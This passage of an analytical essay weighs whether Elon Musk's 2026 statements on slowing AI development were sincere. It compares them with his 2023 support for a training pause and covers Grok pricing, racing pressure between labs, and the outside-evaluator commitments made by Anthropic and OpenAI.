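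Even a company that never catches up can put pressure on the leaders, for instance by charging less. Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the model Musk compared it with, cost $5 and $25. Amodei conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. A company that is behind presumably has some of the same effect, though perhaps less. Nothing public shows that Anthropic or OpenAI hurried a release that autumn because of Grok, so for 2026 this effect is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

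Musk could have answered most of this objection by promising that, once xAI caught up, it would keep to whatever pace the leaders had agreed on. xAI would have lost nothing by promising this while it was behind. He has not made such a promise in public.

### 2023 and 2026 side by side

| | March 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's position | Newly incorporated, with no model | Third in agentic coding, on a ranking Musk cited, behind Anthropic and OpenAI |
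| What Musk supported | A halt of at least six months to training above GPT-4's level | Slower growth in capabilities, with outside evaluators and shared limits |
| Cost of the statement | Almost nothing, since xAI had nothing to halt | Nothing at the time, but acting on it would have meant opening xAI to evaluators and perhaps delaying Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 |
| What he did next | Bought chips (or had just bought them), hired researchers and launched xAI in July | Released Grok 4.7 after 9 days, promised to "keep accelerating" after 12, and signed the accord after 17 |

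The largest difference between 2023 and 2026 is what the other laboratories offered. In 2023 none of the leading ones paused or proposed to, so Musk could say that a pause was never available. In September 2026 nobody offered him a joint halt either, but on the day of his reply Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators in. He could have made the same promise by adding one sentence to his reply, and keeping it would have slowed Grok very little.
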